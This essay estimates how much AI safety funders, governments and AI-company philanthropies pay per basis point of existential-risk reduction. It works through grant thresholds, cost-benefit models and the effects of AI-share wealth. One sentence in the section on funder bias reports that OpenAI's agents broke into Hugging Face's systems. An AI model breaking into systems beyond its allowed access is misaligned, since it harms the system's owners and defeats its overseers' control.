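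This would reverse the gap that Todd reported, since the fund's bar would be lower than Coefficient's. Both accounts could be true, because Todd was describing groups that Good Ventures couldn't or wouldn't fund, while most of Alexander's five had recently received money from Coefficient. The fund could be very selective about groups that Good Ventures doesn't fund and more generous with groups that Coefficient does. If so, it could reduce more risk by moving money from the latter to the former.

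Muehlhauser also knew of discouraging information about some of the fund's grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time would have made the same choices. In those cases, the two funders could disagree about a grant even if they had the same bar. For example, a recommender might expect a project to cost $100 million per basis point, while Coefficient's staff might expect $1 billion because they knew the project's director was about to leave.

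Recommenders work quickly. Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025, but could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. Quick decisions can be worthwhile for one funder and a poor use of another's staff, although Alexander's dilemma assumes they are either good enough for everyone or harmful. Suppose half the grants chosen this way achieve nothing, and the other half remove risk at $50 million per basis point. The average price is then $100 million per basis point, which is still a good buy for a funder willing to pay $200 million. Coefficient's staff might do even more good by creating organisations, which Muehlhauser expected to take up much of the new grantmakers' time.

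Alexander also had larger sums in mind than the fund usually gives. In 2025, it recommended a total of $2.8 million for Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Another $15 million for the round would have raised that total by only $2.3 million. Recommenders who are confident that a group can use its next $500,000 well may know much less about how well it would use its next $10 million.

The process is also slower than Alexander's description suggests. A round takes six to eight months, although the fund usually pays smaller advances, called Speculation Grants, within a month of approving them.

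### The Long-Term Future Fund's bar

The Long-Term Future Fund had no curves. One of its managers investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. In August 2023, Linch Zhang, by then working for the fund, and its head, Caleb Parikh, explained where that threshold lay. Zhang and Parikh (2023) ranked the previous six months' applications by score and added up their costs, starting from the top. They then invented examples that resembled real applications at each level:

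| Budget for six months | Score needed | A grant the fund might add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not stated | A year's stipend for a theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine-learning researcher to develop a new approach to interpretability, the study of how models work inside ($120,000) |
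| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer scientist whose previous grant produced little to move into agent foundations ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel to a conference to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't find important ($2,000) |

The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold score for funding an application was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023, when the fund was short of money and getting more and better applications. The threshold rose although nobody had decided that reducing risk by a basis point was worth less. The scores don't measure cost-effectiveness, so the rise can't be converted into dollars per basis point. Fund managers mainly used the scores to judge whether an application would reach the threshold,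 and scored less carefully when the answer was obvious.

In November 2023, the fund described ten more applications, again fictionalised, that it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. They included requests for $7,000 to finish a paper on teaching AI models social norms, $10,000 to help a British policy researcher get an American green card, $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research, and $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to spend six months moving into AI safety.

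If the grant raised the engineer's chance of a full career in AI safety by ten percentage points, and a career averts 10 microdooms, as in the simplest microdooms model, the fund would have paid $50,000 to avert one microdoom, or $5 million per basis point. In the career calculator, with the risk set at 25%, a career averts about 0.6 microdooms, which makes the price $83 million per basis point. A manager who believed the first model and still rejected the grant would have been unwilling to pay even $5 million per basis point, far below the $1 billion that Habryka, also a manager of the fund, had suggested in 2021. More probably, the managers expected the grant to avert less risk. Neither price includes the engineer's later salary, which someone else would have to pay.

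A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* listed nine more cases at or just below the threshold, without revealing which were funded. The cheapest was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. The most expensive was $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave. If both just meet the same bar, the doctorate has to remove 29 times as much risk as the weekend project. At $100 million per basis point, the doctorate would have to remove 0.175 microdooms and the weekend project 0.006. Nobody can measure effects that small, so a manager can judge only whether the person and the idea seem good enough for the money.

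Price still affected decisions. The fund fairly often offered applicants less than they asked for. If a researcher accepts 80% of the request and does the same work, the price per basis point falls by 20%, which could be enough to make the grant worth funding. But researchers with better-paid alternatives often found the cut unattractive.

Open Philanthropy was also matching donations to the fund in 2023, adding $2 for every $1. Zhang and Parikh advised donors to give elsewhere if they knew of an option at least one to three times as good as the fund's marginal grants. The exact threshold depended on how much good the donors thought Open Philanthropy's money would otherwise have done.

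### Why small grants cost more to assess

In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600 each. It made more grants than Coefficient's technical AI safety team did in 2025, but gave away about 6% as much money.

Reading a proposal, checking references and arranging payment takes about the same work for a $6,000 grant as for a $600,000 one. The fund approved 30% of applications, so if each application cost $3,000 to assess, the fund would have spent about $10,000 on assessment for every grant it made, including the cost of assessing rejected applications. A $6,000 grant would then cost $16,000 in total, making its price per basis point 2.7 times what the grant amount alone implies. The same $10,000 would raise the price by 29% for the average grant, 6% for the $175,000 doctorate and 0.1% for a $10 million grant.

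The difference is larger for a funder with more money relative to its staff time. A Coefficient grantmaker who directs $30 million a year gives away about $120,000 per working day. If those grants are worth twice what they cost, a day's work creates $120,000 of value beyond the money spent. A $6,000 grant that takes a day would have to be worth $126,000, or 21 times its cost, to be as good a use of that day. If the larger grants reduce risk at $100 million per basis point, the small one would have to do so at about $9.5 million per basis point.

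Todd suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors" to new groups that need less than $250,000, and then pass the successful ones on to Open Philanthropy. Such donors may already know the applicants, which makes them easier to assess. The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar advantage because it relied largely on managers who spent most of their time working in the field.

Parikh wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the most exciting grants created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh increasingly considered only grants the charity could handle. Some projects must therefore have gone unfunded even if they would have reduced risk at a low price.

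EA Funds, the part of the charity that ran the Long-Term Future Fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff. The new fund started with about $1 million and usually makes grants of less than $150,000. It hopes to lower the cost of each grant by using one system for vetting, payments and reports. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to be extremely successful, so the price it pays per basis point of risk reduction will depend on a few projects that nobody can identify in advance.

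## Governments

Governments put a price on small risks of death. The United States has about 330 million people, so one basis point of extinction risk amounts to 33,000 expected American deaths. At the official value of about $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $330 billion to the country, excluding any value to people abroad or future generations. That is 330 to 3,300 times most of the stated funding bars.

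The $330 billion is a willingness to pay. To work out how much a government should spend, an economist also needs to know how much risk the money would remove.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

The economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that 4% may not have been the right amount, and he builds a model to find the right amount for AI.

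In the model, an average person divides income between consumption and reducing risk. AI might cause extinction once, at the end of a period of T years. The baseline assumptions are:

- With no spending, the risk r is 1%.
- Money can remove at most a share φ of that risk, set at one half.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a share ξ of the removable part, also one half.
- T is ten years.
- A person's remaining life is worth $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. This falls to about 120 years after allowing for ageing and discounting over the ten years.
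- Future generations count for nothing.

If society spends a share g of GDP every year, the remaining risk is

R = r × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(g × T)].

The best level of spending, x, is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the risk reduction it could buy:

u′(c) = −R′(x) × β × V.

Here u′(c) is the benefit of consuming another dollar, −R′(x) is the risk that another dollar removes, V is the value of future life and β discounts it. Jones assumes that u′(c) rises quickly as consumption falls, which discourages very large sacrifices. For small amounts of spending, the solution is roughly

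g ≈ W − 1 ÷ (ξ × T),

where W is the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 and the second term is 0.2, which gives 40% of GDP. The approximation breaks down at such a high share, and the exact answer is 15.8%.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
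| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

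Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar reduces risk too little to justify spending it. In Jones's approximation, this happens when ξ × T × W is less than 1. The baseline value is 3, so some spending is worthwhile, but the value would fall to 0.6 if money were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%.

By a simple check, however, the supposedly best policy in the baseline result costs about four times as much as it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix units. It measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten years, but the value of life in single years of consumption, so the equations count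 ten years of spending as one.

Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this. The best amount to spend is then zero when ξ × W is less than 1, which means that spending a year's GDP would buy safety worth less than that. In the baseline, ξ × W is 0.3, so the best amount is zero.

Jones's case for heavy spending still holds if the risk is high enough. The best share of GDP to spend depends on the risk and the value of life only through their product, so the corrected answer for a 10% risk is the same as Jones's answer for a 1% risk, 15.8% of GDP a year. At a 5% risk, it is 8.3%, and at risks below about 2.4%, it is zero. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

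In Jones's model, the first dollars spent remove risk at about $800 billion per basis point if the risk is 1%, and about $80 billion if it is 10%. Both prices are far above the ones private funders discuss. Jones bases the effectiveness of spending on what a year of GDP, about $28 trillion, would achieve, and the formula makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective per dollar than the next trillion. The model is therefore a poor guide to small budgets, and even a result of zero would not count against alignment grants. If a project did cost $1 billion per basis point, the United States would get $330 of benefit for each dollar it spent.

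### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider measures that the American government could fund, including vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points (ten basis points). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

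Shulman and Thornley deliberately keep their estimate of the benefit low. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

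These figures imply that each basis point of risk reduction costs at most $40 billion and is worth about $65 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would lower the cost to $8 billion per basis point. If the value of life is also set at $11.8 million and the discount rate at 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

The conclusion depends on the size of the reduction, which is a judgement. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They don't divide the reduction among pandemics, nuclear war and AI. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the cost, so AI spending would have to reduce the risk by about 0.15 basis points to pass the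 same test by itself.

The result also depends on how much the government values a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the minimum benefit would be $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit would be half that, so the measures would need to reduce the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not count the loss of all future generations. A government that did so could justify drastic cuts to pensions and medical care for a minuscule reduction in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. On this view, a democratic government should have a high maximum price based on what its present citizens would pay, while a private foundation may reasonably have a much higher one.

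### What governments actually fund

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money went to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was more than four times the size of the whole fund.

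The partners listed in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* include:

- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- private funders such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

In February, the government promised a second round for the summer. The institute has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Irving and other members of its alignment team had left to found Resolution, so a lack of staff may have influenced the decision more than the price of the projects did.

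The institute's budget is larger. DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no timetable. Spending it all in one year would triple the institute's budget for that year, while spreading it over three years would raise the annual budget by two thirds. Only part of the £120 million would go to alignment. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as misuse and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

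Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research in many fields. Its Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's total budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but this covers all of ARIA's programmes, so Safeguarded AI will probably receive far less.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran an older programme with Open Philanthropy that made $20 million in AI safety grants, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step. If a basis point of risk reduction is worth $330 billion, the grants were worth their cost if they removed at least 0.006 microdooms. A funder willing to pay at most $100 million per basis point would need them to remove at least 20 microdooms.

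### Why governments might spend so little

These programmes would easily be worthwhile at the official value of a life, yet governments don't fund many more of them. Governments have not exhausted the supply of good projects, because Coefficient expects to keep rejecting good proposals. If the work were cheap and scarce, a government willing to pay $330 billion per basis point might find only $500 million worth of good projects, fund them all and stop. Governments may instead expect private funders to pay for the best projects, in which case public money would add less than the projects' total effect suggests.

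Public budgets also don't have to follow cost-benefit analysis. Agencies use the value of a statistical life to judge particular policies, but nobody has to fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs. DSIT based the AI Security Institute's allocation on the cost of maintaining its current operations, so the allocation would stay the same if the value of a statistical life doubled.

Much of the benefit of reducing risk goes to other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and Britain less than 1%, so a government that counts only its own citizens ignores almost everyone it protects. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and reduce the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, but a group of countries could share the cost and all gain. Without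 such an agreement, each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. This could explain why nobody funds the most expensive measures, but not why the United States leaves cheap ones unfunded, since the figure of $330 billion per basis point already excludes the benefit to foreigners.

Officials may also think the risk is lower than alignment funders do. Suppose a project costs $100 million per basis point according to a funder who puts the risk at 10%. An official who puts it at 0.01% but agrees about everything else would calculate a price of $100 billion per basis point, still less than a third of what the reduction is worth to the United States. The official would have to put the risk below about 0.003% to reject the project for that reason alone. Doubts about whether the research would work could explain the rest of the difference, as could a fear that a sudden, large increase in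 public money would do harm.

Low concern about the risk has become a less convincing explanation in Britain. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes Andy Burnham's warning that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute said on the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Neither statement gives a probability that could be used to calculate a price. Burnham's office also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget, but this covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing advanced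 models.

### Grants with several benefits

A university grant for alignment research may reduce existential risk, train researchers and improve national security at once. Economists call such benefits joint outputs. Dividing the grant's cost among them is as arbitrary as dividing the cost of keeping a sheep between its wool and its meat.

Suppose a ministry gives £1 million to a project that it expects to remove 0.002 basis points of risk. If reducing risk were the only purpose, the price would be £500 million per basis point. If the ministry would have paid £700,000 for the training and security benefits alone, the remaining £300,000 buys the risk reduction at £150 million per basis point. If it would have paid the full £1 million for those benefits, the risk reduction is free. Unless the ministry reveals how much it values the other benefits, the grant is consistent with any maximum price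 it might be willing to pay for risk reduction, from zero upwards.

British ministers have said they want several things from alignment research. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and maintain Britain's competitive edge. The science ministry estimates that public research produces an average of £8 in net benefits per pound in the long run. If that average applied to the Alignment Project's £27 million, the fund would be a good investment even if AI posed no existential risk. Faster adoption could also raise the risk, which would make the price of reducing risk higher than a calculation based only on the research suggests.

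Some of the measures Shulman and Thornley propose would protect against both pandemics like Covid-19 and far deadlier ones. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the measures cost, so any protection against a far deadlier pandemic comes at no extra cost. Alignment research has no comparable record of past disasters from which to calculate its benefits other than preventing a catastrophe.

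The American programme had the same ambiguity. The National Science Foundation exists to support science, while Open Philanthropy's main interest in AI was to reduce catastrophic risk. If the foundation would otherwise have funded equally good computer science unrelated to safety, it gave up nothing by choosing safety research. Open Philanthropy's contribution would be better evidence of what a funder will pay to reduce risk, since it had less interest in the academic benefits.

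### What shared funding reveals

A government, a foundation and a company that fund the same project can pay different prices for the same reduction in risk. Suppose a £10 million project would remove 0.1 basis points of risk, but would go ahead only if the government gave £6 million, the foundation £3 million and the company £1 million. If they care only about reducing risk, the government has shown that it would pay at least £60 million per basis point, the foundation £30 million and the company £10 million. These figures reflect how the funders divided the bill, and the company might have paid £5 million if the others had asked.

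The Alignment Project probably works differently, because it grew from £15 million to over £27 million as partners joined. If extra money pays for more projects, £1 million buys the same additional research whichever partner gives it. Partners with the same beliefs would then pay the same marginal price, whether they gave £1 million or £5.6 million. Partners who disagree about the size of the risk could fund the same projects but believe they were paying different prices for reducing it.

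A new partner may also replace public money. If the British government had planned to spend another £5.6 million and dropped that plan when OpenAI joined, OpenAI's contribution would have saved the Treasury money without funding any additional research. A partner may also join because the AI Security Institute selects the projects for it. A foundation short of staff could reasonably pay more per basis point through the Alignment Project than for a grant its own staff had to investigate.

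Contributions in kind are even harder to compare. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a £600 million government package that includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models instead of cash. At face value, the companies would provide up to two thirds of the combined £300 million. If supplying £1 of credits costs them 40p and the laboratory would not otherwise have bought any, their real cost is at most £80 million, less than the government's. The Alignment Project's partners also provide computing power, so adding up their contributions at face value would overstate what they gave up and the price they were willing to pay.

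## Money that comes from AI companies

Gifts of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic could now far exceed everything existing funders spend on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a new fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, expects to commit about $1 billion to AI in 2026. The donors also have other causes, so it is unclear how much of the new money will go to reducing catastrophic risk.

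### The OpenAI Foundation

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in October. 理财随手记 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*, a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance, put it at $167 billion at the end of 2025. AI generated the column from public information, so its totals for the Foundation's giving need some caution. They are $7.6 million in 2024, about $41 million in 2025, and $1 billion approved in the first eight months of 2026, of which the Foundation had paid out several hundred million.

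Almost none of the 2025 money can have gone to reducing catastrophic risk, since $40.5 million of it went to 208 American community nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation now has three programmes: life sciences, civil society and "AI Resilience", which supports technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Manifund projects $250 million for AI safety in 2026, which would be a quarter of the $1 billion approved by August and a smaller share of the full year's total.

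The Foundation announced nearly as much for health and communities in September and October alone. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million, and a partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will put another $50 million into city services.

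The Foundation's long-term plan is to spend an initial $25 billion on health and AI resilience, according to 理财随手记, which doesn't give the amount for each. If a quarter of the $25 billion went to reducing catastrophic risk over ten years, that would be $625 million a year.

OpenAI the company has separately committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This includes AI tools, training and technical help for essential American services, so it isn't comparable with $1 billion in grants.

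### Anthropic and its founders

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the 5% pledge in October, subject to stockholder approval. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, making 5% of the company worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value rose to $2.25 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, or about $158 billion.

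The fund may add much less to alignment grants than its size suggests. Anthropic says that research on safety and interpretability has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it will keep that work inside the company. Its main example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and Anthropic has already committed $200 million to that problem.

The founders' pledge could be worth twice as much as the fund. An estimate from earlier in 2026 put each founder's stake at just over 1.8% of the company. If those stakes haven't changed, 80% of the seven founders' combined stake is about 10% of Anthropic, or $150 billion. The founders aren't legally obliged to keep the pledge, and each can choose different causes.

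Employees will also have money to give. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in donation matching, and an early version of the scheme added $3 for every $1 they gave. But AI workers also give to causes other than AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that a technology podcast prompted them to give the $40 million to help farm animals.

### How larger budgets raise the price

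Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The $40 billion covers giving to all causes. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year.

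Funders who choose well make the cheapest grants first, so a bigger budget pushes them towards projects that remove less risk per dollar. Suppose that a yearly budget of B million dollars removes

5 × ln(1 + B ÷ 100) basis points.

At the margin, the price is then (100 + B) ÷ 5 million dollars per basis point. The first two budgets below are close to Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 and 2026, and the third adds $2 billion, but the curve itself is invented:

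| Yearly budget | Risk removed | Average price per basis point | Marginal price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 8.0 basis points | $50 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 12.0 basis points | $83 million | $220 million |
| $3 billion | 17.2 basis points | $175 million | $620 million |

If two funders have the same beliefs and values, but one spends all its money in 2025 and the other starts in 2028, they could pay very different prices. The first funder's last grant might cost $100 million per basis point of risk removed, and the second's $620 million. In this example, the prices differ only because the field has more money in 2028. Moving money from the second funder to the first would have removed more risk, but the second may have had nothing to give in 2025.

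The price rises less if the supply of projects also grows. With twice as many projects of every quality, the marginal price at $3 billion would be $320 million. With seven and a half times as many, it would stay at $100 million.

New money also has no effect on the price until somebody grants it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend as a result. Coefficient's technical AI safety team roughly tripled its staff as its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and it reports that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Evidently, a shortage of staff had held back good grants at the smaller budget. This is a reason to doubt that the price has risen as steeply as in the table,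 though it is weak evidence about a budget of several billion dollars.

The price of reducing AI risk is limited by what donors could achieve in other causes. On Rethink Priorities' figures, campaigns to free hens from cages do as much good per dollar as reducing existential risk at roughly $100 million per basis point. A donor who accepted those figures would fund the hen campaigns instead once AI grants cost more than that. Funding standards are falling outside AI too. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold from eight to six times its benchmark, which raised the most it will pay for a given benefit by a third.

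### Spending now or later

A funder with AI shares can sell some and make grants now, or keep them in the hope of having more to give later. Waiting reduces risk more only if the value of the shares rises faster than the price of reducing risk.

Suppose a funder has $10 million in shares, and the field's budget will grow from $1 billion now to $3 billion in two years, as in the table. Spending the $10 million today, at $220 million per basis point, averts 4.5 microdooms. If the shares double in two years, spending the $20 million then, at $620 million per basis point, averts 3.2. The shares would have to grow 2.8-fold for waiting to avert as much risk as spending today.

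The shares could also crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for a strategy meeting, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

In the example, a crash of that size leaves the funder with $2 million. If the field's budget falls back to $400 million, the price drops to $100 million per basis point and the $2 million averts 2 microdooms. With a 10% chance of a crash, waiting averts an expected 3.1 microdooms, about a third less than spending now. If there is also a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives within the two years and makes the grant useless, the expected total falls to 2.5 microdooms.

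A crash would hurt many funders at once. The OpenAI Foundation and the AI companies' employees are obviously exposed, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of their wealth in AI. Coefficient has warned that much of the future money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets". Something similar happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. People who had left jobs to start safety projects then had to compete for the remaining funders' money, which raised the standard for getting a grant.

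This gives some funders a reason to sell shares and keep the cash. In the example, $10 million in cash would avert 10 microdooms after a crash, more than twice what it averts today. One of Chen's commenters replied that money may be worth much less after a crash. If slower AI progress caused the crash and halved the risk, the cash would avert 5 microdooms, hardly more than now. Chen pointed out that a crash could have other causes, such as the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, in which case the risk might not fall.

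Early grants can also make later ones more effective. If spending now doubles the supply of projects by training grantmakers and creating organisations, the price of reducing risk by one basis point at a $3 billion budget falls from $620 million to $320 million. A calculation that counts only the risk each grant removes directly therefore understates the case for spending early.

### Would AI wealth bias the grants?

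*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies to stop them, and are too willing to let AI take over from humanity. For grants, this raises the worry that funders who own shares in AI companies will undervalue work that could slow those companies down, such as campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to development.

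Suppose a fund holds $75 billion in AI shares and considers giving $10 million to such a campaign. The campaign would reduce risk by an expected 0.2 basis points, at a price of $50 million per basis point. It also has a 1% chance of winning rules that cut the value of the shares by 10%. The expected loss on the shares is $75 million. If the fund counts that loss as a cost, the price rises to $425 million per basis point.

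A fund can have unselfish reasons to count the loss. If it would have spent all its shares on reducing risk at $200 million per basis point, losing $75 million means giving up 0.375 basis points of risk reduction later, nearly twice what the campaign achieves. If only a quarter of the money would have gone to reducing risk, the fund gives up about 0.09 basis points. The campaign is then worthwhile, even after adding the 0.05 basis points that the $10 million grant could have bought elsewhere. The financial argument for refusing is therefore weakest for funders that plan to spend most of their money on health or communities.

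Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict of interest but might not change what donors prefer to fund. People who choose to work at an AI company are likely to believe that alignment is solvable and that careful companies should build advanced models. Critics therefore expect donations from Anthropic's staff to favour technical research, even if nobody is thinking about the share price.

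Luke Muehlhauser offers a different explanation for why his team at Coefficient funds what it does. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he argues that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument is necessary but only a small part of the work. His examples include export controls on advanced chips and the European Union's draft code of practice for AI, both of which restrict companies. Muehlhauser is defending his own employer, but a funder who agreed with him would give little to public campaigns even if it owned no AI shares.

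Some funders with shares in AI companies also pay for work that is awkward for AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used his money to support groups that want to restrict dangerous AI development. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Stan concludes from that case that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

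Coefficient has committed future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*). Nobody at Coefficient would profit personally from that equity, but higher AI valuations would still pay for more nets.

The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it can appoint the company's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's own board in September. If the Foundation thought OpenAI was moving too fast, it could try to slow the company directly, without making a grant. A public record of grants would miss any risk reduction achieved this way, and any failure to try.

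### Testing the charge with grant data

Manifund's *Trace* lists AI safety grants by funder and recipient, so a researcher could sort them into work that might slow AI companies and work that would not. If owning a stake in AI biases funders against the first kind, those with more of their wealth in AI should give it a smaller share of their grants. The comparison would prove little by itself, because people who are optimistic about AI companies are also more likely to invest in them.

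Changes in a funder's grants over time would be better evidence. Suppose a funder gave 10% of its grants to restrictive policy work, then 2% after its AI shares tripled in value, with the same staff and a steady supply of applicants. A longstanding belief that such work is ineffective couldn't explain the drop. A rebound after the funder sold its shares would be further evidence that the shares had influenced its grants.

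A researcher could also compare how funders treat different companies. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic might readily pay for an investigation of OpenAI but refuse to fund an equally good one of Anthropic. Doubts about whether investigations work wouldn't explain the difference, because they would apply to both. The researcher would have to allow for differences in the companies' conduct, and for the possibility that Anthropic's critics don't want money from its shareholders.

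The most direct test would compare the prices a funder pays to reduce risk through restrictive and technical work. A biased funder would demand more risk reduction per dollar from restrictive work, so its marginal grant might cost $50 million per basis point of risk reduction for restrictive work and $200 million for technical work. To find such a gap, a researcher would need the funder's estimates for the grants it made and for the ones it refused, and Trace has neither.

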